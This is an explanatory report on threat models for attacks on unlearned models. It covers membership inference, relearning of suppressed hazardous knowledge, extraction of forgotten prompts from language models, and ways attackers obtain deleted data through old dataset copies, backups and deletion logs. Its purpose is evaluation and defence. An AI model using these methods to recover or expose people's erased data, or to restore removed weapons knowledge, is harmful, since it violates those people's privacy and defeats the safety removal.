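# Threat models for attacks on unlearned models: how attackers obtain forgotten data and what it lets them do

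## Machine unlearning and why someone would attack an unlearned model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some chosen part of its data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget data and everything derived from it. Unlearning is needed because deleting a file from a company's database doesn't change the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. If the model has memorised the file, it can still reproduce it.

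Attackers target an unlearned model to get at whatever the unlearning left behind, or to exploit the unlearning itself. In many published attacks, the attacker is assumed to already have some of the forgotten data. That is an odd assumption to make about deleted data, though how odd depends largely on why the data had to be deleted.

### Reasons for making a model forget

Privacy law was the original reason for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) repeats, entitles a person to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". A request needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and an organisation can refuse it under any of five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. The European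 Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says people use the right often. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 regulators collected answers from 764 organisations. They found several recurring problems, including difficulty deleting personal data from back-ups, so a record removed from a model can still exist in storage.

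It is less settled whether Article 17 covers personal data held in a model's parameters. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the EDPB said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters, so a model can't be assumed anonymous just because it holds no readable records. If a company trained on unlawfully processed data, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. They may also consider remedies such as retraining. Unlearning appears in the opinion only as an optional safeguard. A company could let people report that a model repeats their data, and then assess which unlearning techniques would help.

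The opinion's test for anonymity is close to a threat model. The chance of extracting somebody's data must be insignificant given "all the means reasonably likely to be used", and regulators are to consider what additional information a person might have and how much time and money they would need to get it. Regulators may expect tougher testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access. Passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

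In India, the Delhi High Court held on 29 May 2026, in a case about online court records, that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. Lawyers quoted in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) doubted that a trained model could fully comply, and had more confidence in filtering its output.

Copyright gives rights holders another way to make much the same demand. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringement. One open question is whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it. Two European courts gave different answers in November 2025. In a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court ruled that parameters holding memorised lyrics were a reproduction even if they stored only probabilities,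 according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. The High Court of England and Wales found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures, reasoning that its weights represent learned patterns and do not store the works, according to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took the view that training a language model involves acts of reproduction, although he considered the questions about training hypothetical in that case.

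Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. If they are right, an extraction attack becomes evidence in court, and unlearning that an attacker can defeat with modest effort may not help the defendant much.

A more recent motive for unlearning is safety, as developers want models to lose knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. WMDP, a benchmark from 2024, measures success by how badly the model answers questions in those fields afterwards. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that this is capability suppression, and that "unlearning" should refer only to the deletion of a precisely specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction but define "unlearning" the opposite way. They call removing the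 effect of specific examples "untraining", and say "unlearning" should mean removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the examples are only a sample.

The disagreement over what "unlearning" means matters for threat models because what an attacker needs can depend on what developers removed. A patient's record is a specific file that few people hold. Weapons knowledge may not correspond to any specific file, and an attacker may need only something similar to the removed material.

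### The datasets, the models and the standard of comparison

The full training set is $D$. The forget set $D_f$ is the part that the model must forget, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ is everything else. A training algorithm $A$ turns $D$ into the original model, $A(D)$. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the original model, the forget set and often the full dataset, and produces the unlearned model, $U(A(D), D, D_f)$. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, $A(D_r)$, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) and the survey *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) both use this setup, with small differences in notation.

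Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as the retrained one. The definition compares distributions because random starting weights and the order of the examples make every training run come out slightly differently. The obvious method is to retrain. A provider can reduce the computation this takes by splitting the data into fragments beforehand and training a model on each, so that a deletion affects only the fragment that held the record. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique. Yoon and colleagues consider exact unlearning rarely attainable for large models.

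Approximate unlearning edits the original model to bring it close to the retrained one, using a fraction of the computation that retraining needs. A common method is gradient ascent on the forget set, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters in the direction that raises the model's error on those examples, until the model gives the forgotten text or label a low probability. This procedure does not guarantee that the edited model matches the retrained one.

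*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) describes a deeper difficulty with methods that use only the trained model and the forget set. If two different training sets produce the same model, removing the same records from each and retraining can produce two models that are far apart. The method's inputs don't determine which of them is the right target.

So how close is close enough? The usual answer comes from differential privacy, a theory of how far one person's data can shift the output of a computation. Even *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), whose title announces a different preference, gives it as the typical formal definition. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every (measurable) set $S$ of possible models,

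$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_r) \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S] + \delta$$

For any property a model could have, the probability that the unlearned model has it is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that the retrained model has it, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The same limit holds with the two models swapped. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, a property that 20% of retrained models have can appear in at most about 22.2% of unlearned models. When $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning.

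The guarantee also applies to anything computed from the unlearned model, including the result of an attacker's test, as Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unseen Threat*. But its inequalities compare the unlearned model only with the retrained one. They do not limit what someone could learn by comparing the unlearned model with a saved copy of the original, even when the unlearning is exact. Proofs are also difficult to obtain for large neural networks, because the standard certificates rest on assumptions about where training ends up that complex models may not meet, so developers mostly rely on experiments.

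Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a model retrained without the forgotten examples may still classify many of them correctly, because it has learned from similar ones. The common experiment of checking whether an unlearned model gets the forgotten examples wrong therefore rests on a misunderstanding. To distinguish examples a model can classify without training on them from those it has to memorise, they use a memorisation score due to Feldman. For an example $x$ with label $y$, the score is the probability that a model trained with $x$ outputs $y$, minus the same probability for a model trained without $x$. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero, since any decent model calls it a cat. A cat that the training set mislabels as a chair scores high, because no model would call it a chair without having trained on that example.

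Unlearning only has to remove residual knowledge, which is anything the unlearned model still reveals about the forgotten data that a model retrained without that data would not. An evaluator cannot tell whether a correct answer about a forgotten example is residual knowledge without checking a retrained model too.

### What the attacker might want

Shafi K. P. and colleagues sort attacks by technique into backdoor, membership inference, adversarial and inversion attacks. Sorting them by the attacker's purpose is more useful for a threat model, because the purpose determines what counts as success and whether it makes sense for the attacker to already have the forgotten data.

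Some attackers want to learn whether a particular record was among those deleted. For example, an attacker who has the names of a hospital's former patients, and perhaps even their records, may want to know whose data the hospital removed from its model. This knowledge alone can harm a patient, since it reveals that their data was in the training set and that they may have wanted it removed.

A more ambitious goal is to recover the deleted content itself, such as the wording of a letter or the face in a photograph. An attacker who already has the exact record gains nothing from this, but one who has half of it might. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) distinguishes between information that looks forgotten under standard tests and information that resists recovery. When someone is trying to extract the information, only its resistance to recovery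 matters.

Another attacker wants the model to recognise or use the forgotten data again. He may already have all of the data but lack the ability the model gained from it, such as recognising the face of a person who withdrew her photographs or answering questions about a hazardous subject. He can try relearning, which means training the unlearned model further until the knowledge comes back. He can also use altered inputs that the model still recognises but a model retrained without the forgotten data would not. The assumption that an attacker has the forgotten data is most plausible for this goal, because he isn't trying to find out what the data contains.

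Unlearning can also expose the data of people who did not request it. Suppose a training set contains two photographs of the same rare bird, and the owner of one withdraws it. The model may then rely on the other photograph alone to name the bird, which raises that photograph's memorisation score and makes its presence in the retain set easier to detect. An attacker seeking to expose retained data is interested in the forget set only as a means to do so.

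Finally, an attacker may only want to cause damage. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoned training data that obstructs forgetting, malicious deletion requests that weaken a model's resistance to manipulated inputs, and inputs designed to increase the computation unlearning requires. Anyone who can contribute data and later request its removal could attempt such attacks.

The difficulty of these attacks depends on whether the attacker has exact forgotten samples (white-box data access), has partial or similar data or knows the unlearning method (grey-box), or has no forgotten samples (black-box).

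### Membership inference and its error rates

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data or its forget set. The attacker needs a candidate record. In the simplest version, she feeds it to the model, measures the model's confidence in the correct answer, and infers that the record was a member if the confidence passes some threshold. This assumes that models do better on examples they have trained on. Developers use the same procedure to check their own unlearning. Shafi K. P. and colleagues count an unlearning process as failed if the attack still identifies the deleted data as training data. The EDPB includes membership inference among the attacks that a company could test against when it claims that a model is anonymous.

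Two rates describe how well such an attack works. Suppose the attacker examines 200 records, of which 100 were in the forget set and 100 were never used to train the model. She labels 30 of the forgotten records and 5 of the others as forgotten. Her true-positive rate is 30%, and her false-positive rate is 5%. Someone guessing at random would have equal rates on average. A stricter threshold usually lowers both rates.

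Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this attack. The attacker is right about only 125 of 200 records, or 62.5%, yet 30 of the 35 she flags as forgotten were in the forget set. If she tests 10,000 candidates, of whom only 100 were in the forget set, then at the same rates she correctly flags 30 and wrongly flags 495, so fewer than 6% of those she flags were in the set. An attacker with a long list of candidates needs a very low false-positive rate for her results to be useful.

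The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition limits these rates directly. Take a single record, and give the attacker either an unlearned model that once trained on it or a retrained model that never did. Let $S$ be the set of models for which she says "yes". The first inequality then becomes

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the true-positive rate can be at most about 5.6% when the false-positive rate is 5%. If she reached a true-positive rate of 30% in this test, over enough repeated runs to rule out luck, the developer's guarantee would be false.

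## Describing what the attacker has: forgotten data and model access

The attacker in that test has both a record and a model to try it on. A threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, has and can do, needs to describe each separately, because having one doesn't imply having the other. For example, anyone can download an openly released model without seeing its training data, and a patient may have a copy of her medical record but no access to the hospital's model.

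Researchers often use the single term "white-box" to cover both the data an attacker has and their access to the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), uses the term in two ways in one taxonomy of attacks. It generally defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. But in its section on altered inputs that fool a classifier, it describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, and doesn't mention the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, counts weights, training procedure and source code as white-box access, but typically not the training data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for data,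 code and documentation.

In work on unlearning, too, "white-box" attackers have different kinds of access. In *WARP* (2025), the attacker has the weights of both the original and the unlearned model. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), the attacker has only the unlearned model's weights, plus a small part of the forget set. In *RUB* (Xuan and Li, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether image models have really forgotten, the attacker has both models and the exact samples that the developer removed.

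The term "black-box" can also mislead, because it may describe only the attacker's access to the model. The attacker in *CRFU* (2025) has black-box access, but also has data from the same distribution as the training set and knows the learning and unlearning algorithms well enough to repeat them. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, would call this attacker grey-box, their label for anyone who has some but not all of the architecture, parameters, algorithms and data. That label doesn't distinguish an attacker who has all the forgotten data but no weights from one who has only the weights. Li and colleagues also give each attack in their survey a single label.

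### Three levels of access to the forgotten data

From here on, this report uses white-box, grey-box and black-box to describe only the attacker's access to forgotten data. Neither NIST nor Liu and colleagues define the terms this way.

With white-box data access, the attacker has the exact forgotten samples, meaning the same image files or text that the developer removed. With grey-box access, the attacker has partial or similar data, or knowledge of the unlearning method. With black-box access, the attacker has no forgotten samples.

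Knowledge of the unlearning method counts as access to data because an attacker can use it to create forgotten examples of his own. He can collect similar data, train a shadow model on it, make that model forget some of the data, and study how it behaves on the examples he knows it has forgotten. This can help him learn what to look for in the target. Since "grey-box" covers several different situations, a threat model should also specify which one applies.

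The level of access also depends on which records the attack targets. Suppose a developer removes 1,000 letters and the attacker has ten of them. If he wants the model to recognise those ten again, he has white-box access. If he targets the other 990, he has grey-box access, and an experimenter should score the attack only on those 990.

An attacker can also have an exact forgotten sample without knowing that it was forgotten. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan et al., 2025) describes the usual membership inference experiment as a game. A challenger trains a model, makes it forget some of its data, and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a forgotten record or one the model never trained on. The attacker must say which it is. The attacker has the record's content but doesn't know whether it was forgotten, so "white-box" would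 overstate the attacker's access. The access is grey-box because the attacker knows the training and unlearning algorithms and can train shadow models.

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, object that attacks on unlearned language models typically start from a supplied forgotten prompt. This may be an example to test for membership, a known question whose answer the model now suppresses, or one item in a pool of candidates. In their method, Targeted Active Search, the attacker has only retained prompts, which are questions he knows are not in the forget set.

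This attacker has black-box data access, but he also has the retained prompts. Au and colleagues assume that the people or companies in the forgotten prompts also appear in the retained ones, so the retained prompts give him names and question wordings to try them in. Without those prompts, he would need to find both elsewhere. A threat model for a black-box attacker should therefore include any other data he has, even though none of it is forgotten.

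### Access to the model, before and after unlearning

Query access means the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Weights access means he can read and change the parameters. It includes query access, since he can run the model himself. He can also train the model further and compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a parameter would change the output.

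How much the attacker learns from a query depends on the interface. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker with query access receives a probability for every class. Au and colleagues' attacker sees only text and has a limited number of queries. One defence Liu and colleagues list is for the provider to return less information, but their survey also describes a membership attack that needs only the model's top label. The attacker perturbs an input and observes how the labels from the original and unlearned models change.

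That attack requires both the original and the unlearned model. Having both is a large advantage because the attacker can look for what changed, even if the unlearning was exact. If the confidence for one face drops from 98% to 10% while it barely moves for a hundred others, the company probably removed that person's photographs.

Zheng and colleagues say an attacker would rarely have both the original and the unlearned model, because a company normally overwrites the first with the second, and compliance rules usually require it to do so at once. Naderloui and colleagues also limit their attacker to querying the final model, and call this the more realistic assumption.

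If a model's weights never leave a company's servers, the original model is probably unavailable to attackers once it is overwritten, but users may have saved its answers. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes an attacker who can query the original and unlearned models but doesn't know their architecture or the unlearning algorithm. An ordinary customer who uses a service before and after an update has similar access, but she has to ask the original model about the right records before it is replaced. That is easy for someone who plans to request the deletion, but not possible for someone who hears about it only after the update. With openly released weights, an attacker doesn't need to plan ahead, because people who downloaded the original model can keep their copies.

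An attacker has one of three levels of data access and one of two kinds of model access, either to the unlearned model alone or to both models, which makes twelve combinations. The published threat models fit these combinations as follows.

| Threat model | What the attacker has or knows besides the model | Data access | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and Li (RUB) | Exact forgotten samples | White-box | Weights, both models |
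| Naderloui and colleagues (RULI) | Candidate records; training and unlearning algorithms | Grey-box | Queries, unlearned model only |
| Zheng and colleagues, with data | A few samples distributed like the training data | Grey-box | Weights, unlearned model only |
| Zheng and colleagues, without data | No training data | Black-box | Weights, unlearned model only |
| Zheng and colleagues, queries | No training data | Black-box | Queries, unlearned model only |
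| Au and colleagues (Targeted Active Search) | Retained prompts | Black-box | Text outputs, unlearned model only |
| *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, relearning | A small part of the forget set | Grey-box | Weights, unlearned model only |
| *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* | Candidate records; a dataset for training shadow models | Grey-box | Queries, both models |
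| *WARP*, stronger setting | Candidate records; unlearning algorithm and its settings | Grey-box | Weights, both models |

Zheng and colleagues study an attacker who tries to infer which class of data a classifier has forgotten. Their three settings differ in both the attacker's access and the attack method, so a difference in success could come from either one. Comparing the settings therefore doesn't show how much access to the data or the weights helps the attacker.

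The grid describes what an attacker has, but not whether he can influence the unlearning itself. Liu and colleagues distinguish people who contribute training data, people who can request deletions and people who only use the model. One person can have all three roles. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* explicitly rules out an attacker who plants poisoned data and then asks for its removal. Other threat models should state just as clearly whether they include such an attacker.

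### Why evaluators assume the strongest attacker

Xuan and Li assume an attacker with about as much access as anyone could have, so that they can measure an upper bound on the information someone could recover. NIST gives a similar reason for studying white-box attacks: to test systems and their defences against the worst case. It adds that researchers in this field have often published defences after testing them only against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences.

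The reasoning can be put precisely. Let $V(a)$ be the highest success rate that any attack could reach with access $a$. If access $b$ includes everything in $a$, then

$$V(a) \le V(b)$$

because an attacker with $b$ can ignore whatever he doesn't need. A model that resists the best possible attack under the strongest access therefore resists everybody with less. The evaluator doesn't need to predict who will attack, or whether the weights will leak next year.

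An experiment measures the success rate $v$ of one particular attack, so we learn only that $v \le V(b)$. Suppose an evaluator with full access recovers 10% of the forgotten images. The best attack with full access might recover 60%, and an attack that uses only queries but is cleverer than the evaluator's might recover 30%. The "upper bound" of 10% would then be too low even for an attacker limited to queries. Xuan and Li acknowledge that their search for altered inputs that bring back the forgotten knowledge doesn't cover every possible alteration, and they treat a failed attack as evidence of forgetting, not as proof.

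The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee bounds what an attacker can do even if he has the weights and the whole forget set, but only in the rows of the grid where the unlearned model is the only model he has.

The RUB attacker has the weights but uses them only to design inputs, and never trains the model further. The relearning attacker in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* has less data and no original model, but he can change the weights, so a model that passes Xuan and Li's test could still fail against him. The RUB attacker also has more access than he needs. His search computes gradients through the unlearned model. From the original model, it uses only the outputs on the forgotten samples, so someone who had saved those outputs could run the attack without the original weights.

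Another criticism of the worst-case assumption is that the attacker it describes may not exist. Zheng and colleagues argue that forgotten data is usually highly confidential and that outsiders can't get it. They think access to the original model is just as unlikely. If they are right on both counts, a high success rate in a worst-case test is weak evidence of real danger. A result of $v = 90\%$ shows that $V(b)$ is at least 90%, but $V(a)$ could still be close to zero for an attacker who has no samples.

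Xuan and Li never explain how an outsider would get the exact samples. They come closest in the impact statement of an earlier version of their paper, where the possible attacker is an untrustworthy service provider. A provider with complete information about both models could use the attack to retrieve information it was supposed to have removed, and so evade laws such as the GDPR. This attacker is believable, but it is an insider that has the samples because it trained on them.

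Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the experiment is meant to show. If a developer claims that a model retains no trace of the forgotten data, the evaluator's attacker doesn't need to be realistic. The exact samples are used to measure what remains, and the developer already has them during unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues make this distinction when they treat the evaluator as an honest model trainer and give him more access than their attacker. But a claim that members of the public can recover what a deployed model has forgotten needs an explanation of how they would get the samples, and RUB doesn't provide one. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity, which considers the "means reasonably likely to be used", also requires such an explanation.

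Zheng and colleagues' premise about confidentiality is too broad. It fits hospital records much better than it fits a published novel, which a developer may have to remove from a model even though libraries have copies.

An evaluation can also assume too weak an attacker. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) considers an attacker who can query the final model and knows the general unlearning procedure, but not one who tailors the attack to the method's internal structure, so a good result is only weak evidence that the method would resist a tailored attack. Naderloui and colleagues make their evaluation stricter in another way. They keep the attacker's access modest but target the most vulnerable records, because they find that tests on randomly chosen records underestimate the leakage. This is a more useful worst case for a developer worried about outside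 attackers, since an outsider with ordinary access may still pick an unusually exposed victim.

### A worked example: a face-recognition service deletes a customer

Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on its customers' photographs, with one class for each customer. Its app accepts any photograph and returns the name of the closest match with a confidence score, or "no match". Ana, who enrolled with 20 photographs, asks the company to erase her data. The company deletes the photographs, runs an approximate unlearning method, and replaces the old model with the unlearned one.

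A stranger who installs the app the following week has only query access to the unlearned model. He has no photographs of Ana and doesn't know that she exists, so his data access is black-box. His position is closest to the queries-only setting of Zheng and colleagues, in which the attacker tries to work out which class the model has lost. Identifying the class gives him Ana's name only if the service still attaches it to that class. He can't search the web for her photographs until he knows who she is.

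An acquaintance is better placed because he has holiday pictures of Ana. They resemble the enrolled photographs but aren't the same files, so his data access is grey-box. He submits one and the app returns "no match". This could mean that the company deleted Ana's data or that she never signed up, and one answer from the final model may not tell him which. If he had also submitted the picture a month earlier and received "Ana, 97%", deletion would be the likely explanation. One of his pictures might be among the 20 that Ana uploaded, which would give him an exact forgotten sample, but he couldn't know that without a record of her uploads.

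Ana knows that her photographs were in the forget set, and she chose when to request the deletion, so she could query the model before and after. If she uploaded the photographs from her phone, she probably still has them, and her data access is white-box. If the app took them with its own camera and sent them straight to the company, she may never have had copies. She can take new pictures of her face, but those are only similar data. She has contributed data, requested a deletion and used the model, which Liu and colleagues treat as separate roles, and they observe that an attacker with more roles is generally stronger. But she has little to learn about herself from an attack, so her most likely reason for running one is to check that the company honored her request. If she targets another customer whose data the company deleted in the same update, her own photographs no longer count as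 exact samples. They give her one known example of a deletion, which is grey-box access at best.

An employee's access depends on the job. An engineer may have the weights of both models, the unlearning code and a log of deletion requests, but no access to stored photographs. A storage administrator may have a back-up that still contains Ana's pictures (regulators have found that companies struggle to delete personal data from back-ups), but no access to the models. An employee with both the photographs and the models matches the attacker that Xuan and Li assume. He can already see what Ana looks like by opening the files, but an attack could give him a model that appears to have forgotten her in ordinary tests and still recognises her when he submits a suitably altered photograph.

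If the company has no copies of the photographs left, no employee has white-box data access. An outside evaluator couldn't run a test that needs the exact samples unless Ana supplied them. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* deals with removing identities when their data is absent, so a company may lack the photographs before unlearning starts.

These people can also pool what they have. If the engineer leaks the unlearned model's weights and the acquaintance adds his holiday pictures, together they have weights access and grey-box data access. They can then try to retrain the model to recognise Ana, although neither has any of the 20 photographs the company deleted.

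## Checking whether the forgotten data is public or has leaked

Ana's acquaintance has pictures of her because they went on holiday together. A stranger who knew her name could find some on the web. If the company had copied her profile photo from a website instead of asking her to upload pictures, the stranger might even find an exact copy of a forgotten sample. Anyone specifying a threat model should check for such sources before assuming that an attacker has the forgotten data or can't get it. It makes sense to check public sources first and those that require a breach or an insider last.

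### Data that is still on the web

Removing a record from a training set or a model doesn't take down the page it came from. LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models, explains in its *Questions, answered* that people who want something off the web entirely must ask the website that hosts it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes someone who found their medical records through one of these datasets, LAION-5B, and wanted them taken down. A LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, since LAION hosted no images.

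What an attacker can find online depends on how the operator collected its data. If it copied public pages, the exact file may still be there. If customers uploaded their pictures privately, a search is more likely to find other pictures of the same person, which is grey-box data access. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, assume that an attacker can easily collect a handful of someone's photographs from social media or public profiles. That assumption is plausible for face recognition but wouldn't hold for X-rays.

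Books and news articles are usually easier to find than private photographs, and an attacker can often get the full text. Even when a search engine removes a news story from its results under the right to be forgotten, the story stays on the publisher's site. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) explains that Google hides the link only from searches that include the name of the person who complained.

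### Published training sets and their old copies

LAION-5B is the best-documented case of a withdrawn training set. It contained more than 5.85 billion captioned web links but no images (LAION, 2023), and companies used it to train commercial models. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset that day and urged anyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

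The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it removed 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected abuse material. It also removed any that matched a list of 399 links from Human Rights Watch, which had warned that they might expose children's private information. But LAION says it can't act on past releases that still circulate through torrents, a form of file sharing with no central owner.

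An old copy gives an attacker the link and the caption. The attacker gets the picture only if the website still hosts it or whoever made the copy also downloaded the images. LAION thinks that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead.

Anyone with both versions can also compare them to see what LAION removed. LAION encourages this so that people with old copies can clean them without downloading everything again. It considers the comparison safe because its filters also removed tens of millions of other links, which hide the sensitive ones.

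A dataset with smaller updates wouldn't have this protection. *MONET* (2026) describes a plan to keep old versions of its large image dataset available for reproducibility and to apply takedown requests only to the latest one. If an update consisted of five takedowns, an attacker could compare the two versions to see which five entries people wanted removed, then get the exact samples from the old version.

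Restricting access to a dataset helps, but it doesn't recover copies that have already been made. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked recordings, will go only to verified researchers who sign an agreement. If a participant withdraws, the researchers must delete that person's data, but existing copies can't be recalled. The consent form for *HABIT* (2026), a video dataset for training robots, warns participants of the same problem. Some researchers also keep using datasets after their creators withdraw them, even in peer-reviewed papers, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024).

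Models trained on the withdrawn data can also stay available. An older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION data, remained on the model-sharing site Hugging Face until the week LAION released the cleaned dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Anyone who downloaded the model before then can keep their copy.

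### Forget sets released with research benchmarks

Researchers often publish the data they make a model forget so that others can repeat the experiment. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces an unlearning method called JensUn and tests it on 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials. The questions and answers are available with the code, so anyone can obtain the exact samples used for unlearning.

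However, the model learned about Salem from whatever texts on the subject were in its original training data, and the 100 questions are only similar to those texts. Researchers using TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, instead train the model on TOFU's own questions and answers and then make it forget some of them, so the published samples are exact in both senses.

If a forget set is published, an experiment can realistically assume that the attacker has white-box access to the data. Its publication supports the same assumption about a deployed model only if the developer used that set to unlearn the model.

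### Breaches, suppliers and backups

If the data was never public, an attacker needs a copy that the operator or one of its suppliers failed to delete. Such copies are common enough that regulators have had to act on them. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) analyses 205 decisions from the first five years of the GDPR in which regulators faulted an organisation's handling of erasure. In 17 of them, the organisation had told someone that it had erased their data when it had done nothing. The French regulator fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for keeping customers' data after deactivating their accounts. The Danish regulator criticised the municipality of Høje-Taastrup for using a supplier whose system couldn't delete data on demand.

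These copies would give an attacker the exact record, but their existence doesn't mean an outsider ever got one. The argument that breaches expose forgotten data comes mainly from Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. They point to data theft in general and to curious hospital staff who open patients' files, but don't estimate how often a breach exposes data that is waiting to be unlearned. An assessor should treat this route as possible and ask about the operator's history.

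Backups need a separate check. Sun and colleagues examined Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine that also stores data. Its backups, called snapshots, have no time limit and no command for deleting a single record, so an administrator has to restore the snapshot, delete the record and make a new snapshot. This took about 24 minutes for 36 million posts from a programming forum. A system of this size therefore has little excuse for leaving deleted records in its backups, but someone has to remember to remove them.

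### The operator's own deletion records

An attacker may find a record in public data or an old backup without learning that anyone asked for its deletion. The operator's deletion records can supply that information. A deletion log may hold only a name or an identification number, but an attacker who matches it to a public photograph knows whose data was forgotten and has a picture to test on the model.

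The GDPR allows organisations to keep such logs as evidence of compliance. But in 2022 the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about erasure requests, according to Sun and colleagues. Notices to other parties create more copies of the list. When a participant withdraws from *BabelFake*, every recipient of the dataset learns which participant IDs to delete. A careless or dishonest recipient who keeps the recordings then knows which ones were meant to be forgotten.

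When Google hid a link, it told the website which page was affected but withheld the requester's name. The BBC, the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the Guardian republished these links, 283 in all by December 2015. Xue and colleagues used them to test whether outsiders could identify the requesters.

Their method relied on Google hiding an article only when the search included the requester's name. They searched for every name in an article together with the article's title. If the article was missing from the results for one name, that person was probably the requester. This identified 80 people, who accounted for 103 of the 283 articles. As a control, they repeated the searches on google.com, where Google wasn't yet hiding the links, and the article appeared every time. The method failed on the other 180 articles, probably because most of the requesters weren't named in them.

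They then tried to find hidden articles without a list. They collected 85,123 articles from the Spanish newspaper El Mundo using search terms related to crime and investigations. Google limits the rate of searches, so they narrowed these to 4,164 articles and 6,410 article-name pairs. They found two hidden articles that nobody had republished, along with the names of the requesters.

Xue and colleagues conjecture that an attacker with more resources could find 30–40% of the hidden news links in the European Union. This is close to their 36% success rate on the British articles, but they already knew that Google had hidden all of those. The two discoveries in the El Mundo experiment show that the attack can work, but they can't confirm the estimate, because nobody knows how many of the 4,164 articles Google had hidden.

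The obvious defence is to hide the article from every search, whoever's name it includes. Xue and colleagues object that many people would call this censorship, and an attacker who already has the article might notice that it never appears. (In Sweden, regulators later fined Google €7 million for notifying websites about removals, as Sun and colleagues report.)

These percentages don't carry over to unlearning, because a search index is not a trained model, but the same kind of comparison might. If a language model answers questions about everyone in a news story except one person, an attacker who has the story has reason to suspect that the developer made the model forget that person.

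### Why operators keep data in order to unlearn it

Most unlearning methods make leaks more likely in one way, because they need the data that the person wants deleted. Gradient ascent, for example, uses the model's error on the forgotten examples, which can't be computed without them. Retraining from scratch needs only the retain set, but it takes a lot of compute. Newatia and colleagues note that operators often process deletion requests in batches, so they may keep the data for months after someone asks them to delete it. The researchers interpret the GDPR as permitting this temporary storage. If an operator has already deleted its copy, it may have to ask the person to send the data again.

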